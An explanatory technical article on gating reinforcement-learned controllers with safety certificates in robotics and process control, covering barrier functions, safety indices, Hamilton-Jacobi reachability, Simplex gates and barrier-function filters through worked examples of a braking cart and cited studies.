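# Gating learned controllers with safety certificates in robotics and process control

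## What it means to gate a learned policy

A safety gate is a component between a controller and the machine it drives that checks each action before the machine carries it out. Engineers in robotics and process control use such gates with controllers trained by reinforcement learning, in which a computer improves a control rule by trial and error against a numerical score. Such a controller can outperform a conventional one and still do something dangerous in a state that its training rarely covered. The gate computes a measure of safety, compares it with a threshold, and then passes, corrects or replaces the action.

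### The control loop and the learned policy

Control engineers call the machine or process being controlled, such as a robot arm or a reactor, the plant. Its state, x, is the list of quantities that determine how it will respond to what happens next, such as position and speed for a car, or temperatures and concentrations for a reactor. Sensors measure the state, the controller computes an action u (a braking force, a valve opening), actuators apply it, and the cycle repeats. The plant also responds to disturbances, d, which the controller does not choose, such as a gust of wind or a change in the feedstock. In symbols, ẋ = f(x, u, d), where ẋ is the rate at which the state changes. Physical limits on brakes, valves and other actuators restrict the available actions, and these limits cause most of the difficulty of safe control.

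A policy is a rule that maps what the controller observes to an action. A learned policy, usually a neural network, is one that reinforcement learning has produced. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (Kushwaha and Biron, 2025) describes the standard training problem as a search for the policy with the highest expected value of Σ γᵗrₜ, where rₜ is the reward at step t and γ is a discount factor of at most 1 that gives later rewards less weight. The designer writes the reward, typically as credit for useful work minus penalties for mishaps. Kushwaha and Biron note that the resulting policy lacks the guarantees of stability and constraint satisfaction that control theory can provide for controllers designed with its methods.

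Maximizing expected reward can favor a policy that occasionally crashes. Suppose a policy earns 100 points on an ordinary run, but one run in 10,000 reaches a state in which it crashes and loses 1,000 points. Its average is still 99.9. A more cautious policy that never crashes but works half a percent more slowly averages 99.5, so the training objective ranks it lower. A crash penalty above 5,000 points would reverse the order, but it still wouldn't limit what the policy does in some other state that occurs once in a million runs. The learner would also have little data on the dangerous state, since 50,000 training runs would reach it about five times.

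Testing alone is not enough to show that a learned policy meets a strict safety requirement. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) cites commercial aviation's figure for an "extremely improbable" failure, a probability of one in a billion per flight hour. A billion hours is about 114,000 years of continuous operation, and each time the policy was retrained, the earlier hours would be in doubt.

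### The three parts of a gated system

A gated system consists of a learned policy, a gate and a fallback controller. At each step, the policy proposes an action. The gate uses the current state and, in most designs, the proposed action to compute whether the plant could still be kept safe afterwards. If so, the gate lets the action through. Otherwise, it alters the action or hands control to the fallback, a simpler controller that engineers trust within a stated region. A car's fallback might brake to a standstill. Fixed-wing aircraft cannot stop in the air, so their fallback flies a safe circle instead.

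Research groups use different terms. Hobbs and colleagues use "primary controller" and "run time assurance mechanism". In *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions*, Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026) divide what they call a safety filter into a fallback policy, a monitor that checks the proposed action, and an intervention scheme that overrides it. The gate consists of the monitor and the intervention scheme.

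The same arrangement works when the controller is a human, as in one of its best-documented successes, which Hobbs and colleagues recount. In May 2016 a student F-16 pilot lost consciousness in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in under ten seconds. Without needing a model of why the pilot had stopped flying, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System detected the coming impact, rolled the wings level and pulled up, recovering the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

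A proof is possible because the gate's test does not depend on the source of the command. Wang and colleagues give three conditions: the plant must start in a set of states within which the fallback controller can hold it, the gate must reject every action that fails the monitor's test, and the fallback controller's own actions must always pass that test. If the plant is in the set now, it will still be there at the next step, because the action applied either passed the test or came from the fallback controller, and both kinds of action keep it in the set. The same reasoning applies at every later step. The argument requires no assumptions about the learned policy, so it holds whether the proposed actions come from a neural network, a pilot or a random number generator.

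The guarantee therefore has to rest on the gate and the fallback controller, the parts that engineers can analyse. Hobbs and colleagues point out that verification does not take more work as the primary controller becomes more complex, and that engineers do not have to repeat it when the primary controller changes. Direct proofs about neural network controllers exist, but in their view the complexity of these systems often rules out rigorous guarantees. *Comparing Run Time Assurance Approaches for Safe Spacecraft Docking* (2021) presents the design as a way to isolate the unverified component from the rest of the loop.

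With a gate in place, the case for safety rests on the plant model, the sensors and the fallback controller instead of the learned policy. Hobbs and colleagues state that a guarantee derived from a model is invalid once the real plant departs significantly from that model. They also warn that a gate is no substitute for some confidence in the primary controller. If the gate overrides the policy at every step, the machine is safe but does no useful work.

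### Two decisions that share a name

People use "gating" for two different decisions. The release decision is whether a trained policy may be deployed at all. People make it once for each version of the policy, based on simulations and trials, and it covers the whole range of conditions the system is likely to meet. The run-time decision is whether the policy's proposed action may reach the plant. Software makes this decision, often many times a second, and each decision covers a single state.

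Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, propose an architecture that separates testing before deployment from a run-time layer. The run-time layer contains the learned controller, a monitor and a verified safe controller that can take over. Testing collects evidence about failures and supplies the failure modes and threshold calibration that the run-time layer uses. They warn that a strong benchmark score for a learned component does not establish that the complete system stays within its limits or fails safely. Their subject is machines that incorporate large pretrained models, but the warning applies to any learned component.

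The release decision and the run-time decision cannot replace each other. Successful tests before release do not prevent a bad action in a state that no test reached. A sound run-time gate does not establish whether the policy is worth running, or whether the gate's assumptions hold at the site where the machine will work. The two decisions also carry different risks. At release, the dangerous error is a false go, which means approving a policy that then fails its safety requirement. Statistical methods can limit how often this happens. At run time, the dangerous error is passing a single action after which nothing can keep the plant safe.

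### Safe now, and safe from now on

The safe set contains every state that currently violates no safety constraint. The recoverable set contains the states from which some allowed sequence of actions keeps the plant in the safe set from now on. Mathematicians call the largest such set the viability kernel. Hobbs and colleagues illustrate the difference with a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour. The car is in the safe set because it has not touched the wall, but it is not in the recoverable set because it will hit the wall in about 14 milliseconds.

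Less extreme numbers show where the edge lies. Let the brakes slow the car by at most a = 8 metres per second every second. From speed v the car needs v²/2a metres to stop, which at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) is 25 metres. At a distance of 30 metres the car is recoverable. At 20 metres it is still in the safe set, but full braking only reduces the speed at impact to about 9 metres per second. One function captures the boundary for a car moving towards the wall:

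h = 2a·(distance to the wall) − v²

At 30 metres, h is 480 − 400 = 80, and at 20 metres, it is 320 − 400 = −80. Under full braking, the two terms shrink at the same rate, so h stays constant, and a car that starts with h at zero stops exactly at the wall.

A gate that checked only whether the current state was in the safe set would allow every action, including full throttle, until the moment of impact, because the harm comes later than the action that causes it. Wabersich, Taylor and colleagues make the same point in *Data-Driven Safety Filters* with the example of a car on a bend. A steering angle that is wrong for a fraction of a second does not put the car off the road at once, but it can take the car to a state from which leaving the road is unavoidable.

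For this reason a safety certificate has to describe recoverable states. A certificate is a function or computation, together with a proof under stated assumptions, showing that the plant can be kept safe from a given state. In the definition Wang and colleagues use, every state where the function is zero or positive must satisfy the constraints, and from each one some control must exist that keeps the plant within that set. The certified set is often smaller than the full recoverable set. If the fallback controller brakes at 4 metres per second squared, it needs 50 metres to stop from the same speed, so a gate that relies on it must intervene at twice the distance, although harder braking would still stop the car in time.

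The proof also holds only if its assumptions do. On a wet road that allows a deceleration of only 5, the car at 30 metres needs 40 metres to stop, so it can no longer avoid the wall. A gate that still uses a = 8 would compute h = 80, which indicates a comfortable margin.

Researchers use "safe set" for both ideas. Hobbs et al. and Wang et al. call the larger set the "constraint set" and reserve "safe set" for a part of it that a controller can keep the plant inside.

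### The gate and the emergency shutdown system

A gate is different from the emergency shutdown system that hazardous plants usually already have. The shutdown system has its own sensors, logic and valves or circuit breakers, and takes no part in normal control. It stops the process when a pressure or temperature crosses a trip limit. Under functional safety standards, such as IEC 61511 for the process industries, engineers assess how much risk this protection must remove and how likely it is to fail.

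A gate works inside the control loop and is meant to keep the plant running. It needs a model of the plant and an estimate of its whole state, and it commonly shares sensors and a computer with the controller it supervises. If a shared thermometer sticks at a harmless reading, the learned policy and the gate both receive the false value, while a shutdown system with a separate thermometer still trips. A good gate should make trips rarer by correcting actions before the plant nears its limit, but this does not justify removing the shutdown system or relaxing its trip limits.

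### Sign conventions and origins

Three functions appear throughout the field, and they do not agree on which direction means danger.

| Function | Where engineers use it | Where the plant should stay | Sign of growing danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barrier function, h | Control theory and robotics | h ≥ 0 | h falls |
| Safety index, φ | Robotics, especially near people | φ ≤ 0 | φ rises |
| Safeness Index, S | Chemical process control | S below a set threshold | S rises |

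For the car at 30 metres, h = 80, so reversing the sign would give φ = −80. S has no fixed zero point, so its value can't be interpreted without a stated threshold. Some papers don't follow the table's conventions. Kushwaha and Biron, for example, write the safe set as h ≤ 0. An engineer who copies a constraint from a paper without checking its sign can build a gate that steers the plant towards the hazard.

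The robotics notation also has a separate symbol for the constraint itself. In *Safe and Efficient Exploration of Human Models During Human-Robot Interaction* (2022), φ₀ is the required distance between robot and person minus the actual distance, so the safe set is where φ₀ ≤ 0. A robot can satisfy this constraint and still be moving too fast to stop in time. The index φ is therefore a second function, designed so that the robot can always remain where both φ and φ₀ are zero or negative.

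The mathematics behind gating is older than reinforcement learning. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, trace it to Nagumo, who showed in the 1940s that, under mild smoothness conditions, a system never leaves the set h ≥ 0 if and only if h is not falling at any point on the boundary. Prajna and Jadbabaie (2004), in *Safety Verification of Hybrid Systems Using Barrier Certificates*, extended the idea to prove the safety of systems that mix continuous motion with discrete switching. Their function B is positive on every unsafe state, zero or negative on every starting state, and never increasing where it equals zero, whatever the disturbance. Finding such a function proves safety without computing the paths the system might take. This method verifies a system whose controller is already fixed, but a gate has to choose among actions. In robotics, the safe set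 algorithm, which Carnegie Mellon University's *Research Overview* credits to Liu and Tomizuka in 2014, chooses actions that reduce φ whenever it reaches zero. Liu (2017), in *Designing Robot Behavior in Human-Robot Interactions*, ran it as a short-term safety planner beside a long-term planner for efficiency. In control theory, Ames and co-authors developed the modern control barrier function, which requires that some allowed action satisfy ḣ ≥ −α(h), where ḣ is the rate of change of h and α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. This condition lets h fall while it is large but not at the boundary. An earlier version in effect required ḣ ≥ 0 throughout the set, so the car would have to brake at full force however far away the wall was. Wei and Liu (2019), in *Safe Control Algorithms Using Energy Functions*, later showed that the safe set algorithm and the barrier method are variants of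 one scheme, though the barrier method can correct an action before φ reaches zero.

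## Building the safety measure

A cart on a straight track is simple enough to work through by hand, yet it raises most of the difficulties of building a certificate. The cart is d metres from a wall and moves towards it at v metres per second. The action u is the cart's acceleration, so a negative u means braking, and ḋ = −v and v̇ = u. The action can range from −2 to +2 m/s², and the cart never travels faster than 4 m/s. The only safety constraint is that the cart must not hit the wall, which we write as d ≥ 0.

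At d = 2 m and v = 3 m/s, the cart is in the safe set but not in the recoverable set. Its maximum braking is a = 2 m/s², so it needs v²/(2a) = 2.25 m to stop and hits the wall at 1 m/s even under full braking. Distance alone is therefore not enough to certify safety, and the measure must combine it with speed. Engineers can derive such a function from the physics, build it by adding rates of change to the original constraint, or compute it numerically.

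### The barrier condition

The control barrier function of Ames and colleagues requires that some allowed action satisfy ḣ ≥ −α(h) at every state in the region of interest. The simplest choice of α is a straight line, which gives

dh/dt ≥ −γh

where γ is a positive constant measured per second. The condition lets h fall, but only at a rate proportional to what is left of it.

The condition ḣ + γh ≥ 0 keeps the plant in the set h ≥ 0 because it prevents e^(γt)h from decreasing. The derivative of that product is e^(γt)(ḣ + γh), which is never negative while the condition holds. Therefore h(t) ≥ h(0)e^(−γt), so if h starts above zero, it can shrink towards zero but cannot cross it.

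For the cart, a suitable function is the distance that would remain after full braking:

h = d − v²/(2a)

This is the earlier formula for the car divided by 2a, so that h is now in metres. (When the cart is stationary or moving away from the wall, h is d.) Its rate of change is ḣ = −v(1 + u/a). For every metre travelled, h falls by one metre when coasting, by two under full acceleration, and not at all under full braking. The cart therefore always has an action that meets the condition when h ≥ 0, so h is a valid barrier function.

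Substituting ḣ into the condition and solving for u gives the limit that the gate enforces:

u ≤ a(γh/v − 1)

If d = 4 m and v = 3 m/s, then h = 4 − 2.25 = 1.75 m. With γ = 1 per second, the limit is 2 × (1.75/3 − 1) = −0.83 m/s², so the cart must already be braking. With γ = 2 per second, it is 2 × (3.5/3 − 1) = +0.33 m/s², so the policy may still speed the cart up a little.

### What γ trades off

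Both settings of γ certify the same states, those with h ≥ 0, but γ determines how early the gate starts to act. A cart cruising at 3 m/s has to begin braking 5.25 m from the wall if γ = 1, and 3.75 m from it if γ = 2. As γ grows, this distance approaches 2.25 m, where only full braking can stop the cart in time. A small γ therefore reduces performance, because the gate slows the cart where it could safely have gone faster.

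In return, a small γ leaves some braking in reserve. Suppose the policy always outputs full acceleration and the gate always applies the largest permitted u. Simulating the cart from 4 m away at 3 m/s gives a peak braking of about 1.4 m/s² for γ = 1 and about 1.7 m/s² for γ = 2. Now suppose the track is slippery and the brakes can deliver only 1.5 m/s², while the gate is still set for 2. With γ = 1, the required braking stays within what the brakes can deliver, and the cart does not hit the wall. With γ = 2, the required braking passes 1.5 m/s² when the cart is about 1.5 m away, and the cart hits the wall at about 0.6 m/s.

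A smaller γ makes the condition stricter inside the certified set but weaker outside it, where h is negative and must rise at a rate of at least γ|h|. *A Comprehensive Review on Control Barrier Functions* (Zhao, Yan and colleagues, 2025) associates large values of γ with fast convergence and small ones with weak enforcement, which holds outside the set. The review also covers nonlinear forms of α, such as powers, logarithms and exponentials, which let the strictness vary with h.

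Ames and colleagues see a practical advantage in how the condition works outside the set. If noise or a modelling error pushes the plant slightly out, any controller that meets the condition brings it back. The cart does not get this benefit, because the set h ≥ 0 is exactly the set of states from which it can recover. At 2 m and 3 m/s, for example, h is −0.25 m, and the condition requires u ≤ −2.17 m/s² for γ = 1 and u ≤ −2.33 m/s² for γ = 2, both of which need more braking than the cart can produce. Using a = 1.5 in h instead of 2 certifies fewer states but lets the cart return after a small violation, since full braking then makes h rise at a rate of v/3.

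### Finding a barrier function

The cart's h came from the stopping-distance formula. It also fits a more general method from Ames and colleagues, which defines h as the smallest margin the plant would reach during a chosen evasive manoeuvre. For the cart, that manoeuvre is full braking.

Where no closed formula is available, engineers can search for h by computer. Ames and colleagues describe one method for plants whose equations are polynomials. The designer supplies a controller that is meant to keep the plant safe, and the computer looks for a polynomial h that is negative wherever the plant violates the constraint and for which the supplied controller satisfies the barrier condition. To check these requirements, the computer tries to write certain expressions as sums of squared polynomials, which can never be negative. A single algebraic identity then covers all states at once, which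 matters because checking each state separately would be impossible. Some of the unknowns multiply each other, which standard solvers cannot handle, so the usual procedure alternates between two groups of unknowns, solving for one while holding the other fixed. Researchers have used this method to find barriers for lane keeping and adaptive cruise control.

The search may return a much smaller set than the plant could stay in. This is a weakness of the search, not the barrier condition. Ames and colleagues prove that if some controller can keep the plant inside a closed and bounded set h ≥ 0, and the slope of h is nonzero everywhere on the boundary, then h satisfies the barrier condition on that set for some α. Wabersich and colleagues consider finding barrier functions an open research question, especially when the actuators have limits.

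### Relative degree

Distance also fails as a barrier function because the action u does not appear in its condition. With h = d, the condition becomes −v ≥ −γd, and the gate's choice of action cannot change whether this holds at that moment. The relative degree of a quantity is the number of times it must be differentiated before the action appears. The first derivative of d is −v and the second is −u, so distance has relative degree 2. The stopping-distance barrier already contains the speed, so it has relative degree 1 while the cart is moving towards the wall.

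Relative degree 2 is common in robotics because many constraints concern position, while motors produce forces, which affect acceleration. Ames and colleagues describe a simulated two-legged robot that must place each foot on a stepping stone. They keep the swinging foot inside one circle and outside another, so that its path ends on the stone. Both constraints concern the foot's position and the robot is driven by joint torques, so they have relative degree 2.

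A higher-order barrier function handles this by stacking two conditions. Moon, Orosz and Fathy (2026), in *Designing Barrier Functions for Graceful Safety Control*, set out the construction for an object approaching a wall. For the cart, it starts from h = d and defines

h₂ = ḣ + γ₁h = γ₁d − v

The gate then applies the barrier condition to h₂, using a second constant γ₂. This keeps h₂ ≥ 0, which means v ≤ γ₁d. While that holds, the distance cannot shrink faster than exponentially, so it never reaches zero. The condition now contains the action u and limits it to u ≤ γ₁γ₂d − (γ₁ + γ₂)v.

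The guarantee holds only if d ≥ 0 and v ≤ γ₁d at the start. In a simulation by Moon and colleagues, an object must stay at least 2 m from a wall, and γ₁ is 4.5 per second. When the object starts 4 m from the wall, the certified set permits speeds up to 9 m/s, but they launch it at 25 m/s. It hits the wall, even though the simulation does not limit its acceleration. When it starts 9 m away, where the permitted speed is 31.5 m/s, it does not hit the wall. They propose a constraint whose required correction grows without bound as the object nears the wall. This prevented the collisions, but only with very high accelerations that a machine like the cart could not produce.

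Actuator limits can also force the set to exclude states from which the cart could stop in time. At the edge of the set, where v = γ₁d, the gate must enforce u ≤ −γ₁v. At 4 m/s, the brakes can do this only if γ₁ is at most 0.5 per second. But the set contains the state with d = 4 m and v = 3 m/s only if γ₁ is at least 3/4 = 0.75 per second, and braking at the edge from 3 m/s would then take 2.25 m/s², which is more than the brakes can deliver. So no set of this shape that the brakes can maintain contains this state, although the cart could stop from there with 1.75 m to spare.

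The straight line v = γ₁d causes the problem. Replacing γ₁d with the curve 2√d gives v ≤ 2√d, which is the same as d ≥ v²/4 and restores the exact stopping distance. But the standard construction requires a differentiable function, and the slope of √d becomes infinite at the wall.

### The safety index

The safety index from robotics deals with relative degree in much the same way, but it uses the opposite sign and a different rule for when to act. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Real-time Safety Index Adaptation for Parameter-varying Systems via Determinant Gradient Ascend*, give the general form:

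φₙ = (1 + a₁s)(1 + a₂s)…(1 + aₙs)φ₀

Here φ₀ is the original constraint and s means "take the rate of change". With n = 1, the formula is φ₁ = φ₀ + a₁φ̇₀. The designer adds factors until the first derivative of φ contains the action. Each constant must be positive so that the roots of the product are real and negative, which prevents φ₀ from overshooting zero.

For the cart, φ₀ = d_min − d, where d_min is the required clearance, and φ̇₀ = v. Writing k for the constant and adding an optional margin σ gives

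φ = σ + d_min − d + kv

The cart satisfies φ ≤ 0 when its distance is at least σ + d_min + kv. With σ and d_min set to zero, this set is the same as the higher-order barrier's with γ₁ = 1/k, but the gate follows a different rule. It leaves the policy's actions unchanged while φ is negative, and once φ reaches zero it requires φ to fall at a rate of at least η, a small positive number.

In *Safe Adaptation with Multiplicative Uncertainties Using Robust Safe Set Algorithm*, Noren, Zhao and Liu (2021) give two conditions for a valid index. The action must be able to influence φ̇, and a plant that starts safely and obeys the rule must stay within the original constraint. They assume the controller can apply an action of any size. Every positive k would then work for the cart, because it could always brake hard enough.

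Limited braking restricts the choice of k. The index changes at the rate φ̇ = v + ku. Under full braking this is v − 2k, so φ stops rising only if k ≥ v/2. At the top speed of 4 m/s, that requires k ≥ 2 seconds, plus η/2 if the index must fall. Zhao, He and Liu (2022), in *Probabilistic Safeguard for Reinforcement Learning Using Safety Index Guided Gaussian Process Models*, derive a similar rule for plants known only from sampled movements. In every sampled state, k must exceed roughly the distance lost in one step divided by the speed shed in that step, with allowances for gaps between samples and for errors in the learned model. For the cart at top speed, the ratio without these allowances is again 4/2 = 2 seconds.

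With k = 2 and no extra margins, the state at 4 m and 3 m/s has φ = −4 + 6 = +2, so the index rejects it. The stopping-distance barrier accepts it, with h = 1.75 m. At 3 m/s the index requires 6 m of clearance, although stopping takes 2.25 m, because a single k has to serve every speed. Stopping distance curves upwards with speed, and the straight line kv has to be as steep as that curve is at 4 m/s.

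With k = 1, the cart can stop from every state that the index accepts. But if the cart is 4 m away at 4 m/s, where φ = 0, φ rises to +1 even under full braking before it falls again. Although the cart stops exactly at the wall, the rise breaks the gate's rule, so the proof fails. Part of the clearance at k = 2 therefore serves to keep the proof simple.

The shape of the index matters as much as k. In the cart's notation, Zhao, He and Liu's index is φ = σ + d_minⁿ − dⁿ + kv, which raises the distance to a power n. Noren and colleagues use n = 2, following Liu and Tomizuka's original safe set algorithm. The table gives the smallest distance each version allows when σ and d_min are zero and k is the smallest value that lets full braking stop φ from rising at the edge of the set.

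| Measure | At 1 m/s | At 3 m/s | At 4 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping-distance barrier | 0.25 m | 2.25 m | 4 m |
| Index with n = 1, k = 2 | 2 m | 6 m | 8 m |
| Index with n = 2, k = 64 | 8 m | 13.9 m | 16 m |
| Index with n = ½, k = ½ | 0.25 m | 2.25 m | 4 m |

Squaring the distance makes the index even more conservative for this cart, while taking the square root of the distance reproduces the stopping distance exactly. However, with the square-root version, full braking at the edge only keeps φ from rising, so it cannot meet a rule that requires φ to fall there. How conservative a safety index is therefore depends largely on the formula its designer picks, and a formula that suits a robot arm with powerful motors may not suit a cart with weak brakes.

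A falling index also does not prove that the plant is safe. If the cart starts 2 m from the wall at 3 m/s, the index with k = 2 starts at +4 and falls steadily under full braking, but it is still at +2 when the cart hits the wall one second later. The guarantee applies to plants that start with both φ and φ₀ at or below zero. For others, the rule ensures only that φ decreases, and the plant may violate the constraint before φ reaches zero.

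The right k also changes with the machine. If the cart picks up a load that halves its braking to 1 m/s², k must rise from 2 to 4 seconds. For more complex plants, designers find the constants with the same sum-of-squares methods they use for barrier functions. Chen and colleagues report that this can take more than ten minutes even for a simple model of a wheeled vehicle, which is too long for a drone that has just picked up a parcel. They instead adjust the old constants with a formula prepared in advance, which is fast enough to run during operation. They leave open what happens during the adjustment, when the gate may have no action that satisfies its rule.

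### Hamilton-Jacobi reachability

Both methods so far rely on a designer to propose a formula. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability computes the measure from the model instead. It takes the constraint, the equations of motion and the actuator limits, and produces a value function V for every state:

V(x) = the largest, over all allowed sequences of actions, of the smallest margin the plant will ever have

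The margin at a state is its distance from the edge of the safe set, with a negative sign outside the set. Each sequence of actions starting from a state has a smallest margin along the way, and V is the largest value of that minimum that any sequence can achieve. If V is zero or positive, some sequence keeps the plant safe from then on; otherwise, every sequence leads to a violation. The states with V ≥ 0 therefore form the largest recoverable set, or viability kernel, and no certificate can correctly cover a state outside it.

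For the cart, the margin is d and the best sequence is full braking, so V = d − v²/(2a), the same function as the barrier h. A computer would compute V by working backwards. In half-second steps of full braking, a cart at 2 m and 3 m/s moves to 0.75 m and 2 m/s, then to 0 m and 1 m/s, and then would come to rest 0.25 m beyond the face of the wall, where the margin is −0.25 m. The cart can do no better from the state before that, so that state takes the same value, and two more backward steps carry the value to the starting state.

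In general, the computer lays a grid over the states and begins by setting V equal to the margin at each point. It then repeatedly replaces each value with the smaller of two numbers: the margin at that point, and the best V that any allowed action can reach in one short step. When the values stop changing, the computation has finished. In continuous time this becomes the Hamilton-Jacobi equation, which Wabersich and colleagues write in a form equivalent to

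0 = min{ margin(x) − V(x), max over u of V̇ }

At each state, either the worst moment is now and V equals the current safety margin, or the worst moment is still to come and the best action keeps V constant. The solution gives both the safe set and a controller that always applies the action that maximizes V̇.

The method can account for disturbances by assuming that they always act as harmfully as their stated bounds allow. If a slope can accelerate the cart towards the wall by up to 0.5 m/s², the net braking drops to 1.5 m/s², and V at 4 m and 3 m/s falls from 1.75 m to 1 m.

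The computation becomes impractical as the number of state variables grows. Wabersich and colleagues used a grid of 101 by 201 points for a pendulum with two state variables, and the calculation took about a minute on an ordinary laptop. With 100 points along each axis, four variables need 100 million points, and six need a trillion. If the time grew only in proportion to the number of points, the four-variable problem would take more than three days and the six-variable one more than 90 years. Storing one eight-byte number per point for six variables would require eight terabytes. A drone flying freely has twelve variables for its position, orientation and rates of motion. To reduce the computation, researchers have tried splitting the problem into smaller ones, starting from an earlier solution, and approximating V with neural networks.

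### Comparing the three methods

| | Barrier function | Safety index | Hamilton-Jacobi value function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model knowledge | Equations of motion and actuator limits | A worst-case bound on how strongly the action can lower φ, from equations or samples | Equations of motion, actuator limits and disturbance bounds over the whole grid |
| Guarantee | The plant stays where h ≥ 0 | The plant stays where φ ≤ 0 and φ₀ ≤ 0 | As for a barrier, and every state with V < 0 is beyond saving |
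| Conservatism | Depends on the h the designer finds | Depends on the formula and its constants, often high with weak actuators | None in theory, a small buffer for numerical error in practice |
| Clearance for the cart at 3 m/s | 2.25 m | 6 m with n = 1 | 2.25 m |

The index needs the least information. For the cart, it required only the top speed and the weakest braking the designer is prepared to assume. If the brakes turn out to be stronger, the certificate remains valid. The index therefore suits a machine whose full dynamics are uncertain, provided that the machine can do its job without the lost space. The barrier function and the value function gave an exact answer only because the braking limit was exact.

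Wabersich and colleagues compared a barrier function with a value function on an upright pendulum whose motor can deliver 3 newton-metres of torque. Their constraint allows the pendulum to lean up to 0.3 radians, but the torque from gravity exceeds the motor's at about half that angle, so the motor cannot bring the pendulum back from many of the allowed states. Both gates kept the pendulum within its limits. The set of states certified by the value function contained the barrier function's set and was notably larger. The barrier gate corrected the action more smoothly because it began to act before the boundary. The value-function gate switched to its own controller at the boundary, which made the motor command jump back and forth. The pendulum had two state variables and an exactly known model, the conditions that best suit grid computation.

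The methods can also be combined by using a value function computed on a grid as a barrier function, which provides both the larger set and the smoother correction. Wabersich and colleagues describe several ways of doing this. It makes sense whenever the grid is feasible to compute. For larger plants, designers have to propose a barrier function or index and then prove that it is valid. Yun, Li and Azizan (2026), in *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, argue that this explicit construction also scales poorly and often produces overly cautious behaviour. They instead use barriers built from a backup manoeuvre that the gate simulates as it runs, and they test them on a quadrotor with ten state variables.

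## Choosing what the gate does: pass, correct or replace

When the cart is 4 m from the wall and moving at 3 m/s, h is 1.75 m. Suppose the learned policy proposes an acceleration of +1 m/s². The gate can pass this action, correct it to −0.83 m/s² (the highest value the barrier condition allows with γ = 1), or replace it with full braking at −2 m/s². The table shows the cart after 0.1 s of each action.

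| Response | Action | Speed after 0.1 s | h after 0.1 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | +1 m/s² | 3.10 m/s | 1.29 m |
| Correct | −0.83 m/s² | 2.92 m/s | 1.58 m |
| Replace | −2 m/s² | 2.80 m/s | 1.75 m |

After any of the three, h is still above zero and the cart can stop in time. A gate that checks only this condition would pass the action. A barrier filter would correct it, and a gate that switches to the fallback controller whenever h drops below 2 m would already be braking. If the gate kept passing +1, h would reach zero after 0.37 seconds, and from then on only full braking would prevent a collision.

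### The Simplex architecture

A Simplex gate either passes the policy's action unchanged or hands the plant to the fallback controller. Engineers first proposed the design for trying out new, complex controllers on safety-critical machines, as Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) recount in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*. At each step, the gate works as follows:

1. Predict the plant's next state under the policy's action.
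2. If that state lies in the region from which the fallback controller can recover, apply the action.
3. Otherwise, switch to the fallback controller.
4. Keep the fallback in charge until a separate rule for switching back allows the policy to return.

Nesti and colleagues built such a gate for a pendulum that a motor keeps upright by turning a horizontal arm. Their monitor computes xᵀPx from the angles and speeds of the arm and the pole. The matrix P defines an ellipsoid of states from which the fallback can recover the pole, and xᵀPx equals 1 on its surface. The monitor runs every 2 milliseconds, and the calculation takes less than half a microsecond. In one trial, the neural network drove the pole towards instability after a push, but the monitor switched to the fallback, which brought the pole back.

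The same monitor also switches to the fallback if no new output arrives from the network in time. The controller needs a new value every 4 milliseconds, and the network's output took between 0.3 and almost 4 milliseconds to arrive. The network runs under ordinary Linux, which does not guarantee response times. Nesti and colleagues left out the prediction in step 1 and tested the current state instead. They acknowledge that a single bad action could then carry the pole beyond recovery, but this never happened in their experiments, and they consider the ellipsoid much smaller than the true recoverable region.

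Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture*, measured how much such a gate reduces performance. Their delivery robot has to stay within 1 m of a planned path. The fallback steers towards a point 1 m ahead on the path and drives at no more than 0.5 m/s. To find the states from which it can recover, the researchers simulated it from 11,907 starting states on 100 random paths each. They then drove a simulated robot around a track with square corners 30 times with each controller. One of the two learned policies was deliberately undertrained.

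| Controller | Largest deviation from the path | Average speed |
|---|---|---|
| Fallback alone | 0.539 m | 0.490 m/s |
| Learned policy alone | 1.375 m | 0.730 m/s |
| Learned policy with gate | 0.708 m | 0.492 m/s |
| Undertrained policy alone | 2.753 m | 0.805 m/s |
| Undertrained policy with gate | 0.936 m | 0.500 m/s |

The gate kept both policies within the 1 m limit, which neither met alone. But with the gate, the fully trained policy was no faster than the fallback alone and strayed further from the path, so using it had no benefit on this track. This is probably because the fallback keeps control for at least 12.45 seconds after each switch. At 0.5 m/s the robot covers about 6 m in that time, and the straights are only 7.5 or 10 m long, so the policy regains control shortly before the next corner. On a gently curving track, the gate left the policy's speed almost unchanged at 0.543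 m/s, compared with 0.498 m/s for the fallback alone.

The table also shows a weakness in the analysis behind the gate. According to the 1.19 million simulations, the fallback should never let the robot stray more than 0.681 m, yet both gated policies exceeded this. Jäger and colleagues attribute the 0.936 m deviation to sharp corners, which produced situations their simulations had not covered. The 1 m limit held because it was about 0.3 m above the simulated maximum.

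### The barrier-function filter

A barrier filter looks for the smallest change to the policy's action that satisfies the barrier condition. It applies to plants of the form ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u, in which the action enters linearly, as motor torques do in most robots. At each step it solves

minimize ½‖u − u_policy‖² subject to ∇h(x)·(f(x) + g(x)u) ≥ −α(h(x)), with u within the actuator limits

Here ∇h lists how steeply h changes with each state variable, so the left side of the constraint is ḣ. The procedure has three steps:

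1. Evaluate h and its slopes at the current state.
2. If the policy's action satisfies the constraint, pass it.
3. Otherwise, apply the nearest action that does.

This is called a quadratic program because the quantity to minimize is quadratic and the constraints are linear. Such problems have a single best solution, which standard software finds quickly. For the cart, the solution is the smaller of the policy's +1 and the limit of −0.83.

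With more than one actuator, the filter can keep the harmless part of an action. Suppose the cart can also move sideways, and the policy outputs +1 m/s² towards the wall and +0.5 m/s² along it. The barrier condition restricts only the motion towards the wall, so the filter changes the first acceleration to −0.83 m/s² and keeps the second, whereas a Simplex gate would replace both.

Which action is "nearest" depends on the units. If a car's action is a steering angle in radians and a wheel torque in newton-metres, the formula treats a change of one radian (about 57 degrees) as equal to a change of one newton-metre, which the driver would hardly notice. An unscaled filter would therefore correct the car almost entirely by steering. Designers avoid this by first dividing each component by its normal range.

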